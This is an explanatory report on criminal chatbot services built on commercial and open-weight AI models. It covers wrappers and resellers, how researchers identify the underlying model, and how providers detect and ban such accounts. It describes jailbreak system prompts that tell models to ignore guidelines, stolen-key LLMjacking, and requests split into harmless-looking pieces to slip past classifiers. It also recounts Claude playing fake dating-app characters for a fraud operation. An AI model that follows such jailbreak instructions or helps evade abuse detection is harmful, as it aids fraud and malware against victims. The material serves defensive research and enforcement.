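# Taking down criminal services built on commercial AI models

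## What criminal AI services are and what they depend on

A criminal AI service is a product that is marketed to criminals and relies on an AI model for its main function. Most look like ordinary chatbot subscriptions. The customer pays a monthly fee, asks for a phishing email or malware, and gets an answer that ChatGPT or Claude would normally refuse to give. Others build the model into a larger kit for stealing logins or diverting payments.

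Hardly any sellers have trained their own model, because training takes computing power, data and expertise that small criminal groups lack. Ciancaglini and Sancho, in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, surveyed the market at the end of 2025 for the security company Trend Micro and found no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure. Many sellers instead use a model provider, a company that runs a model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Software connects to the provider's model through an API, an interface for programs, and sends an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. Providers train their models to refuse harmful requests, so these sellers usually also need a jailbreak, an input written to make the model produce what its safeguards are meant to refuse. Other sellers use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters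 anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. Versions without the refusals circulate openly and need no jailbreak.

The trade began in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) traces it back to WormGPT, which its maker announced on the underground site Hack Forums in March 2023 and released in June for roughly €60 to €100 a month. It ran on GPT-J, a small open-weight model from 2021. On 8 August the journalist Brian Krebs published the maker's name, and WormGPT closed the same day, with its developers blaming the press attention. FraudGPT and other imitators appeared that same summer. People kept using the WormGPT name, and Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots that used it but probably had no connection to the original. Simonovich examined two versions that worked through Telegram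 bots. One, from October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and the other, advertised in February 2025, passed requests to xAI's model Grok. Xanthorox, which promised a private model for $300 a month, came next. In February 2026 sellers launched EvilTokens, a phishing kit with AI tools for exploiting the mailboxes it broke into.

### Four kinds of service

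These products differ most in how they get hold of a model's output, and the difference decides who can stop them.

A wrapper passes its customers' requests to someone else's model behind its own name and interface. Kriminal, a chatbot on the open web with plans from $12.99 to $99 a month, is a well-documented case. Its sellers told a cybercrime network that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API." But ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* showed in August 2026 that the code the site sends to every visitor's browser named its suppliers. Grok handled all the ordinary chat, OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many different models, supplied Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, and Anthropic's Claude was listed for long documents. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* notes that the evidence is stronger for Grok than for Claude,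 because the chatbot also named Grok when researchers asked, while the link to Claude rests on the code alone. Xanthorox's sellers similarly advertised a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI", but Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) traced it to several commercial products, including Google's own Gemini.

Resellers sell access to the model itself, through accounts or keys they control without the provider's permission. The security company Sophos has seen forum sellers offer brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and access through shared accounts. Some resellers open accounts under false details. Others steal keys or cloud credentials and run the model at the victim's expense, which is known as LLMjacking. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a network it calls Storm-2139, which used exposed customer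 credentials.

Many people who buy unauthorised access have no criminal purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a commercial market in discounted access to leading models, which arose because providers block some countries, including China, where many AI researchers work. The sellers break the providers' terms, but a doctoral student who buys access to run an experiment is not a customer of a criminal AI service. The two markets are still connected. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers regularly steal keys from One API and New API, open-source tools popular with people who face censorship at home, and that the stolen keys supply a black market.

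The model is one of several components in a crime kit. Others may include fake login pages, servers that collect what victims type, and customer support. A rented package of this sort is called phishing-as-a-service. According to Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, EvilTokens cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month after that, and its AI tools searched stolen mailboxes for the people who handle money.

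The remaining kind runs an open-weight model on the seller's own or rented servers. Luciferus, which appeared on the forum Exploit in August 2026, is probably one of these. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that its sellers claimed to use a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, while researchers at Sophos judged, with low confidence, that it was Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. When the researchers asked the cheapest tier for a simple program to control someone else's computer, it supplied source code, which they did not run. Running an open-weight model appeals to sellers because nobody else can patch a copy they have already downloaded, whereas a provider that patches its own model against a jailbreak can break every service that relied on that jailbreak.

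A criminal AI service may do less than it advertises. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026), a Russian newspaper article, covers a study by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University, whose analysts examined the leaked source code of one service. They found an open Mistral model with instructions to act as an AI without limits. It answered from public articles on cybersecurity. The advertised automatic port scanning and self-altering viruses did not exist. More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid.

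This one leak doesn't establish a limit on the technology, and the service in it seems to have been a poor product more than a sign of what its model could do. Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote at the end of 2025 that no uncensored model available for download was as powerful as the version of Gemini behind Xanthorox. But in the study that Kommersant covers, from a year later, open-weight models matched closed ones on cyber tasks.

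Nobody has a good count of how many services fall into each category. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of models without safeguards, identified 188 web applications and 543 models behind them, but the applications mostly offered general uncensored chat, some of it erotic role-play, so the total overstates the criminal trade. The same study found 32 listings on three underground forums. The categories also overlap, since a wrapper can run on stolen keys, and Kriminal sent part of its traffic to open-weight models on other companies' machines. Rapid7, another security company, describes many of the services on sale in 2026 as short-lived rebrands or public models at inflated prices. Some sellers deliver nothing. For *Malla*, an early study of these services, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) paid for several that they never received access to.

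### From the customer to the model and back

A request to a wrapper passes through several companies' systems before it reaches a model. A customer who wants a phishing email, for example, opens the seller's website (the storefront) or messages a bot on Telegram. The website needs a domain, the name that a browser turns into a server's address. The seller buys the domain from a registrar, and a registry manages all domains with the same ending, such as .com or .ai. The seller usually rents the server from a hosting firm. Many sellers also use a proxy, a relay run by a company such as Cloudflare, to hide the server's real address from visitors.

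The request then reaches the wrapper server, where the seller's software checks that the customer has credit left and adds a system prompt, a standing set of instructions that goes to the model with every request. In a wrapper, the system prompt normally contains the jailbreak. The software attaches an API key and sends everything to the model provider, or to a router such as OpenRouter that passes it on. The provider's system checks the key, charges the account and runs the model. The answer returns by the same route, and the customer sees it under the seller's brand.

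Customers pay the seller, nearly always in cryptocurrency, and the seller pays the model provider for what the customers use. Kriminal took payments through NowPayments, a processor that did not ask for proof of identity. Its code contained links to the billing pages where its operators topped up their credit with xAI and OpenRouter. When a service runs on stolen keys, the provider bills the company whose key was stolen instead of the seller.

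Each party along this path can break it at one point, and each knows something different about it.

| Party | What it can do | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | Suspend the domain | The buyer's name and payment details, true or false |
| Registry | Suspend any domain under its ending, even if the registrar will not | Which registrar sold the name and where it points |
| Hosting firm or proxy | Switch off the server, or stop relaying traffic to it | Visitors' addresses and traffic volume; sometimes content, if it looks |
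| Messaging platform | Delete the channel or bot | Posts, members and messages to the bot |
| Payment firm | Close the seller's account, freeze funds it holds | Amounts, dates and wallets, but rarely what the customer bought |
| Model provider | Revoke the key, ban the account | Every request and answer in full, plus billing details |
| Inference host or router | Revoke the key, ban the account | Requests and answers that pass through it |
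| Police | Seize servers, search homes, arrest operators | Little at first, then whatever records the law lets them demand |

The inference host in the table is a company that runs models, often open-weight ones, on its servers for paying customers. A seller can use a host to run an open-weight model without owning hardware, but the host can read the requests and close the account.

The model provider has the clearest view of what a wrapper is for, because the system prompt arrives in plain text with each request on the same account. The provider cannot see who the customers are, since all their requests come from the wrapper's server. If requests pass through a router, the provider cannot identify the seller either. Payment records contain no prompts, but they can show a service's income, because many cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger. Lin and colleagues used such records to add up 84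 payments to two WormGPT addresses, worth $28,325 in under two months.

ThreatDown argues that this division of knowledge makes a service like Kriminal resilient. Cloudflare sees traffic without knowing its purpose, NowPayments sees a payment without knowing what it bought, and defenders must file a dozen separate complaints with companies that each hold a fragment of the information. This is partly right, but it slightly understates what a proxy can learn, because a proxy of this kind usually decrypts the traffic it carries. Its operator is limited mostly by policy and attention. ThreatDown also leaves out an advantage for defenders. Kriminal relied on legitimate companies, such as Google Cloud, whose staff answer abuse reports, so a complaint has a chance of working. Some older criminal operations used bulletproof hosting, whose owners sell servers on the promise that they will ignore such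 reports.

Companies can also combine their fragments of information. Greig reports that Microsoft worked with Cloudflare, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the tracing firm TRM Labs and others on the EvilTokens takedown. It is unclear whether anyone did the same for Kriminal. Grok's rules forbid jailbreaking and reselling its output, but according to SiliconANGLE there was no public word in August 2026 on any action against the accounts behind Kriminal.

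### How they differ from botnets

Police and technology companies have long taken down botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. The operator needs servers to send commands, and defenders attack those, but the computing runs on the victims' machines, which no supplier can withdraw. Older phishing kits are similar, because a criminal who has a copy of the pages can put them on a new server and carry on.

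A wrapper or a reseller has no such stock. It gets every answer it sells from a model that belongs to someone else, so its supply can stop without any seizure or arrest. Lin and colleagues found that three criminal services, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, stopped working when OpenAI retired two old models on 4 January 2024 as part of its normal product cycle. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe the same weakness in malware that gets code from a commercial model while it runs. They write that it is "effectively a kill switch" when the provider notices and revokes the key.

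Revoking a key is less final for a chatbot service, because the seller controls the server between the customers and the model and can put in a new key or switch to a different model without the customers having to do anything. Google disabled all the accounts it had identified with Xanthorox, but Xanthorox also used other companies' models. Kriminal's list of suppliers would have given it a similar fallback. When a key is revoked, such a seller loses some hours or days and perhaps some prepaid credit. The disruption is greater when the provider can also recognise the replacement account, or when the other suppliers act at the same time.

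Crime kits depend on AI models less than a wrapper does but more than a botnet does. Without its models, EvilTokens would have lost the tools that picked out whom to defraud. But the part that tricked victims into granting access to their mailboxes did not need a model to respond each time, and criminals could have read the mail themselves, though more slowly.

A seller who has downloaded an open-weight model no longer needs a model provider, only computing power. If the seller gets that from an inference host, the host can read the prompts and cut off the account. A firm that rents out bare servers will typically notice little more than a busy machine until someone complains. If the seller runs the model on hardware at home, there is no computing supplier to contact, and outsiders can close only the domain, the Telegram channel and the payment account.

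## Working out which model a service runs on

Only the company that runs a model can cut off a criminal service's access to it, so anyone who wants that done first has to find out which company it is. Sellers have good reasons to hide this. If they name the company, it may close their account, and they can probably charge more by claiming to own a private, custom-built model than by admitting that they resell Gemini.

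A model's name doesn't always identify a company that can act against the service. It does for closed models such as GPT-4 or Gemini, which run only on servers controlled by their developers or the developers' partners. But anyone can run a copy of Mixtral or Llama, so those names show who trained the model but not who is running it. Once the right provider is known, it still has to find the seller's account among those of its other customers.

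### The Malla study

Lin and colleagues at Indiana University Bloomington made the first systematic attempt to find these services and identify their models. They searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 keywords related to language models, and collected 13,353 listings covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. After a first sorting by GPT-4, the researchers checked the remaining listings by hand. Only 25 advertised a criminal AI service. These came from 11 sellers and covered 14 services.

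The study's total of 212 is much larger because it also includes 198 chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where users can build a chatbot on top of an existing model. The researchers asked each candidate for malicious code, phishing emails and scam pages, making each request three times. Their test was lenient, since one usable answer was enough for a chatbot to be counted. The average Poe chatbot that passed produced code that compiled in only 26% of its answers to requests for malware.

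Of the 14 services on sale, the researchers obtained nine, two as free samples and seven by paying.

| Service | Price in 2023 | Model | Main evidence | Status in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | Hosting page | Working |
| FreedomGPT | $10 per 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored | Seller's files, classifier | Working |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not named (jailbreak prompts) | – | Working |
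| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | Not named (jailbreak prompts) | – | Working |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic | Website gone |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | Network traffic, classifier | Website gone |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | Source code | Model retired |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | Source code | Model retired |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 per 50 messages | Davinci-003 | Seller's claim, classifier | Model retired |
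| WormGPT | €109 a month | Unknown | Paid for, never received | – |
| FraudGPT | €90 a month | Unknown | Paid for, never received | – |
| BLACKHATGPT | $199 a month | Unknown | Paid for, never received | – |
| DarkBERT | $90 a month | Unknown | Seller refused the sale | – |
| DarkBARD | $80 a month | Unknown | Not obtained | – |

The researchers found eight underlying models across the services and the public chatbots. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003), two came from Anthropic (Claude-instant and Claude-2-100k), and two were open-weight (Pygmalion-13B and Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored). GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 public chatbots. Of the 205 cases made up of those chatbots and the seven paid services whose model the researchers could identify, 202 depended on OpenAI or Anthropic. That share partly reflects where the researchers looked, since Poe and FlowGPT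 offered users a fixed set of models.

The researchers also collected 182 jailbreak prompts. Many were close to prompts that already circulated for free, and produced similar output. In one comparison, malware code from XXXGPT matched code that the researchers had made with a public jailbreak, apart from the comments. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used no jailbreak because they ran on older Davinci models, which lacked the refusal training of GPT-3.5.

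Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did worse than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. The nine services wrote programs to attack two publicly known software flaws, but none of the programs worked. In a test using a mix of emails, 83 people in the United States recognised 78% of the phishing emails from these services, against 69% of phishing emails that predated ChatGPT. These results come from the models of 2023, so they are weak evidence of what a wrapper around a current model can do.

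### Four kinds of evidence

Source code is the clearest evidence of which model a service runs on, when researchers can get it. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT were sold as programs, and the researchers read in the code which OpenAI model each one called. Code also revealed Kriminal's suppliers and the Mistral model behind the leaked Russian service. The method works on a large scale too. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it to identify the 64 AI services behind 513 open-source projects that repackage free AI access. But code shows only what the program called when someone copied it, and a seller can switch models the next day.

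When a service runs on the seller's own server, researchers can inspect the traffic between that server and their browser. This helps if the seller's software passes on details the customer doesn't need. EscapeGPT's traffic, for example, included the name of GPT-3.5. DarkGPT's traffic was inconclusive, so the researchers had only the chatbot's own claim as evidence.

The easiest way to identify a service's model is to read its hosting page. Poe and FlowGPT list the model behind each chatbot, and the researchers identified the models of all 198 public chatbots this way. XXXGPT's seller had put a demonstration copy on Poe, so its model was listed there too.

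For the three services that these methods left in doubt, Lin and colleagues tried to infer the model from its output. Models differ in how they phrase explanations and lay out code, and a program can learn to recognise these differences. The researchers sent 20 requests for malicious code to each of six candidate models, repeating each request six times at each of 21 randomness settings, and collected 15,114 answers. They converted the text and code in each answer into numbers and trained a neural network to identify which model had written it. On answers held back from training, the network had a precision and a recall of 0.87, meaning that about 87% of the answers it attributed to a model came from that model, and it identified about 87% of each model's answers. It matched DarkGPT to Davinci-003, EscapeGPT to GPT-3.5 and FreedomGPT to Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, which agreed with the clues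 the researchers already had.

The agreement makes those three identifications fairly convincing. The classifier alone would be weaker evidence, because it can only choose among six models and would misidentify a service built on any other. Six was a reasonable number in 2023. Two years later, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* counted 11,598 uncensored models on the sharing site Hugging Face alone, about three-quarters of them compressed versions of other models. Models that similar would be very hard to tell apart by their answers. However, a defender who wants to know whether to contact OpenAI or Google doesn't need to distinguish them.

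### What happened after the researchers reported it

The researchers sent their findings to Poe, FlowGPT, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose Llama models were the basis for some of the uncensored models. Poe asked for the names of the chatbots in November 2023. FlowGPT had not replied when the researchers submitted the paper, and the paper does not describe what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did.

By March 2024, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe were still available, as were 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT. Lin and colleagues found no clear evidence that their report had caused the removals. XXXGPT's demonstration account on Poe stayed up throughout. The model's name was on the page and the platforms could delete any chatbot, so identification was not the obstacle. OpenAI was less able to act than the platforms because Poe was the intermediary between it and the people who had built the chatbots.

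Five of the nine paid services had stopped working by then. Three lost their model when OpenAI retired it. The websites of the other two had shut down, and the study doesn't establish why.

### Services that never existed

The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT in cryptocurrency through the services' websites. All three were supposed to email access automatically once the payment cleared, but the researchers received nothing. Users of underground forums complained of the same experience with WormGPT and called FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD scams. So the study has no evidence of a working product for five of the 14 services, including the two most famous.

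This means that a count of listings is mostly a count of advertisements, though it doesn't prove that nobody ever received anything. Sellers are wary of researchers, and DarkBERT's seller broke off the sale after questions about what the product could do. In March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings were still up, although only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained still worked.

It also affects how to interpret the $28,325 that the researchers traced to two WormGPT addresses. The payments show how much buyers would pay for a promised uncensored model, but not what they received. They ran from 20 July to 12 September 2023, ending five weeks after WormGPT's makers had announced its closure, so some buyers may have been paying an imitator. The shop that took the researchers' money also used the name, calling its product "WormGPT v4". Shutting down a shop like that would mainly protect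 other criminals from fraud.

In 2025 The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported a warning from Dave Tyson of Apollo Information Systems that there were hundreds of uncensored models on the dark web. That is easy to believe, given how many are on Hugging Face, but it is not a count of working services, and anyone can give a downloaded model a new name and logo.

### WormGPT as a brand

The two WormGPT versions that Simonovich examined in 2025 worked, and their answers revealed which models they ran on. The first had a Telegram channel with about 7,500 members. Its seller had instructed it not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model", and it described technical features that match Mixtral's design. The other said it was Grok, and its instructions told it to bypass Grok's guardrails. Within a few days of Simonovich obtaining those instructions, the seller changed them to stop the chatbot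 from revealing them.

A chatbot's statement about which model it runs on is weak evidence on its own. The seller can instruct it to give any name, and models sometimes get their own name wrong because they were trained on other models' output. The seller's hidden instructions to the chatbot are stronger evidence, since a seller has little reason to mention Mixtral there unless the service uses it.

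Simonovich's findings pointed to xAI and Mistral. xAI could look for the account sending those instructions to Grok and close it, but Mistral could do the same only if the seller was using Mistral's own servers. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, neither company had answered emailed questions by publication.

Another version, WormGPT 4, went on sale around 27 September 2025 for $50 a month, or $220 for permanent access with the source code. Researchers at Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, got it to write a ransom note and a script that encrypts all the PDF files on a Windows computer. They could not determine which model it ran on, and the sellers would not say whether they were using a jailbreak. No public evidence connects it to the "v4" shop of 2023 or to the original WormGPT.

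Unit 42 describes both WormGPT 4 and KawaiiGPT, a free tool that appeared on GitHub in July 2025, as purpose-built, but there is little evidence for either description. KawaiiGPT's maker says that it is a custom model, which Unit 42 did not verify. Unit 42 installed it in less than five minutes, which suggests that the model runs somewhere else, and an update on its Telegram channel mentioned work involving Grok and Claude, so it may well be another wrapper. The $220 price for WormGPT 4's full code would be remarkably low if someone had spent a lot of money training the model.

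### Wrong labels and multiple models

Sellers with no crime to hide also mislabel models. *Real Money, Fake Models* tested three popular unofficial resellers to see whether they supplied the models they charged for. One test was fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. Of 24 model connections, 11 failed this test, and three more gave answers noticeably different from the official model's. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% on a set of medical exam questions when bought from Google and about 37% when bought through the resellers.

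Fingerprinting is probabilistic, and the researchers say that a match supports an identification but does not prove it. The result also holds only for the period of the test, because a reseller can swap models at any time. If criminal resellers do the same, some of the access sold as "Claude" or "GPT" on underground forums comes from a cheaper model, and Anthropic or OpenAI could not shut it off in response to a complaint.

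Many services use models from more than one supplier, so defenders who identify one model behind such a service have found only part of its supply. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* could identify the models for only 65 of the 188 web applications it studied. Of those 65, 52 used at least one uncensored open-weight model. About four in five of the 52 offered a choice of models, and most also offered closed or safety-trained ones. One of them, the erotic role-play site Muah.AI, had renamed two open-weight models "LLMv1" and "LLMv2", which hid their origin from customers.

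### How Google confirmed the Xanthorox case

Xanthorox shows how evidence gathered from outside a service can lead to an account that a provider can close. Its seller advertised a private model, denied relying on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and charged up to $2,500 a year. In *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*, Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested the seller's claims one at a time. The chatbot wrote good malicious code but could not search the internet and had no information about fairly recent software flaws.

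The jailbreak indicated that the chatbot ran on a commercial model rather than a private one. The seller had instructed it at length to ignore all guidelines and moral limits, and its extra training seemed to serve the same purpose. A seller running a private model could have avoided this work by downloading one that doesn't refuse requests. The chatbot also said repeatedly that it was Gemini Pro, which runs only on Google's infrastructure. Sancho and colleagues inferred the exact version from the amount of text the chatbot said it could handle, but this inference was less reliable because it depended on the chatbot being right about itself.

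They suspected that Xanthorox's dependence on Google also explained some of the product's gaps. A seller who relies on Google has to avoid activity that Google might notice, and Xanthorox's terms threatened to ban customers who used it to make phishing sites.

The researchers then sent their findings to Google, which checked its records and confirmed that Xanthorox had been using Google's models in violation of its rules. If researchers tell a provider what they typed into a service and when, the provider can in principle search its records for those words and find the account that sent them. Google Threat Intelligence Group later listed the four open-source tools the seller had used to build the product, including LibreChat and Open WebUI, which are ordinary chat interfaces. The group did not name the other commercial models that Xanthorox used, so it is unclear whether their providers closed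 any accounts.

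## Banning accounts at the model provider

Google found the Xanthorox accounts after outside researchers brought it evidence, but a provider cannot depend on such help. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), so software must have made nearly all of those decisions. People investigate far fewer accounts, and the criminal cases that Anthropic and OpenAI publish come mostly from those investigations.

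### From a warning to a ban

The earliest check happens at sign-up, when software compares a new account's email address, network address and other details with those that criminals have used before. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a North Korean group that infects software developers through fake job interviews. On 22 October 2024 the group opened four accounts, using network addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic's software banned two of the accounts before anyone had typed a prompt, and the group never went back to the other two. A ban at this stage prevents any misuse of the account, but it only works against people who reuse known details.

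Once an account is in use, the provider runs classifiers, programs that score requests and answers for signs of prohibited activity such as writing malware. Criminals can make detection harder by splitting the work across requests. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for pieces of code that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. A classifier that looks at one request at a time will let many of these pieces through, so the provider also has to look for patterns across conversations.

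Other leads come from outside the provider. WhatsApp pointed OpenAI to a scam operation in Cambodia, and an independent researcher told Anthropic about a Telegram bot for romance scammers.

An analyst then reads the suspicious conversations and compares them with outside evidence, such as forum posts and domain records. OpenAI tied the malware developer to Russian-speaking criminal groups because evidence of the work appeared in a Telegram channel that those groups used. The analyst also looks for the operator's other accounts, which may share a payment card, a network address or a habit, such as sending the same unusual instructions. *Cyber Operation* (2025) also includes a phishing case, in which OpenAI connected an account to a known hacking group partly because the account's registered email address had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

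These links vary in strength. Thousands of strangers can share one network address if they use the same VPN, a service that hides a user's location, while very few people share a payment card. But an analyst who ignores links will miss accounts that look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a team in Russia that built software for attack drones. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the team, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work. An analyst who reviewed any of those eight on its own would have found no reason to ban it, though the team could easily have moved the drone project to that account.

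The provider bans an account by disabling its logins and revoking its API keys. It then tries to turn what it learned into new detection rules. After one criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, Anthropic began building a classifier to detect that type of attack. It also sent technical indicators to other companies. These are details such as domains, network addresses and file fingerprints that a company can search for in its own records. Providers sometimes send them to the police as well.

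### False alarms

Criminals are rare among a provider's users, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest people. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to criminals. Its detector flags 90% of the criminal accounts and 0.1% of the honest ones. That 0.1% is the false-positive rate, and it sounds low. The detector flags 900 criminal accounts, but it also flags 9,999 honest ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to criminals:

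900 / (900 + 9,999) ≈ 0.083

If the provider banned everyone the detector flagged, about eleven of every twelve people banned would be honest. A detector that caught all 1,000 criminals would barely help, because it would raise the share of criminals among those banned only from about 8% to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 47%.

A second check helps more, if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose it looks for links to accounts the provider has already banned, and it also flags 80% of the criminals and 1% of the honest users that the first check flagged. That leaves 720 criminal accounts and about 100 honest ones, so nearly nine in ten are criminal. At 15 minutes each, analysts could review these 820 accounts in 205 hours, whereas the original 10,899 would take more than 2,700. However, the two checks together miss 280 of the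 1,000 criminals.

In practice the mistakes won't be fully independent, because a security researcher who studies malware and connects through a VPN may trigger both checks. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes Anthropic's verification programme, which lets defenders continue work that its safeguards might otherwise block.

A provider can safely ban accounts without review when nearly all of them are bad. If 1,000 new accounts arrive from a network built to open fake accounts, for example, a few mistaken bans do little harm. Banning without review is probably how a company can ban millions of accounts in six months, although Anthropic doesn't publish a breakdown.

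Anthropic publishes figures on appeals. The table combines the 2026 figures with those in Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its later update for the second half of 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
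| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and reversals rose about 25-fold. This could be because Anthropic made more mistakes as it banned more people or because it reviewed appeals more generously, but the published figures don't show which.

Reversals came to 0.37% of all bans in the first half of 2026. The share of bans that were mistaken could be higher, because only about 3.5 appeals arrived for every 100 bans and an honest user may move to another company's chatbot without appealing. It could also be lower, because some criminals may win their appeals. The detector's false-positive rate is a separate measure, since it is a share of all honest accounts, not of banned ones.

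The totals are also a poor measure of crime, because they include bans for breaking Anthropic's usage policy, its commercial or consumer terms, or its rule on which countries it serves. A student banned for using Claude from an unsupported country counts the same as a ransomware seller. What the totals include may have changed, since Anthropic's page for early 2025 mentions only the usage policy.

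### Three cases

The effect of a ban depends heavily on whether the criminals used the model only to build their product or need it to run the product.

A seller in the United Kingdom, whom Anthropic calls GTG-5004, used Claude to build ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment to unlock them. From at least January 2025, the seller advertised on the forums Dread, CryptBB and Nulled, offering the ransomware for $400, a full kit with a control panel for $800, and a tool to hide programs from antivirus software for $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without Claude.

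Anthropic banned the seller's account and added ways to detect people uploading, changing or generating malware. The seller lacked skill and relied on Claude to program, so the ban did more damage than it would have done to a good programmer, but only until the seller found another model that would do the work. The ransomware did not need Claude to run, so copies that customers had already bought would have kept working. The seller also kept the source code, the website, the forum accounts and the money. Anthropic does not report whether the sales stopped.

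In the case described in OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025), removing the product mattered more than banning the accounts. A Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to improve malware that posed as Crosshair-X, a popular video game tool. The developer put the fake tool in a public code repository, where players could download it. The malware could steal passwords and login sessions, and it alerted the developer through Telegram.

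The developer carefully set up each ChatGPT account with a temporary email address, used it for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it and opened another. Banning such an account takes almost nothing from its owner, who has already finished with it. OpenAI's automated detection still found the activity, and the company that hosted the code took down the repository. The takedown stopped the code from reaching new victims, which no ban could have done.

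OpenAI saw no sign of wide distribution and thought it had caught the operation early. Some samples had reached VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files for scanning, so the malware was probably already in use. It is hard to know how far it would have spread without the takedown. OpenAI writes only that quick reporting and cooperation "may have" reduced the impact.

The third case, from Anthropic's September 2026 report, involves a product that needed the model continuously. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps whose customers, mostly in the United States, believed they were talking to real people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 characters played by Claude. They sent about 2.36 million messages and talked with at least 25,000 people. Customers had a message allowance and paid for more when they used it up. The studio also hired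 real people, roughly one for every three AI characters, to make video calls and follow customers on social media, which made the apps look genuine.

The fraud was hard to see from the conversations. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, even when a customer disclosed a serious illness. No single conversation showed how the apps made money, so an investigator had to connect the accounts, the apps and their payment system to recognise the fraud.

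Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, including those of its employees. Such a ban directly affects the product, because the characters cannot answer without a model. But the apps, the hired workers and the customers' payment accounts remained, and the studio could have connected a different model. Anthropic therefore shared its findings with other AI companies and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps got past their app-store reviews. It does not report whether the apps were removed or how much money their customers lost.

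### Coming back, or going elsewhere

A criminal may need little more than a new email address to open a new account, so the value of a ban depends on how quickly the provider can recognise the same person again. If a criminal needs one hour to replace an account and the provider takes two weeks to find the replacement, bans block the criminal's access about 0.3% of the time. If the provider takes two hours, the figure is 33%. Providers can also make accounts harder to replace, for example by asking for a phone number or identity document, but criminals have automated some of those steps. One group that Anthropic investigated ran software that passed identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces and saved the verified accounts for later use.

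In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts belonging to the operator of a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic reports that the operator regained access within days and was soon using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The platform was not a scam service, but the case shows how quickly a determined operator may return after a ban. Networks now exist to supply replacement accounts.

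Criminals can also switch models, as the sellers of Xanthorox and Kriminal could. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that criminals may use different models at different stages of the same operation. The Telegram bot for romance scammers, which had more than 10,000 monthly users, offered several models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence.

The effect of losing access to one model depends on what it contributed. OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT gave the Russian-speaking malware developer anything unavailable from public sources. If that is right, losing ChatGPT would mostly have slowed the developer down. The ransomware seller, who apparently couldn't program at that level, had more to lose but could recover most of it by switching to any capable model that would answer the same requests.

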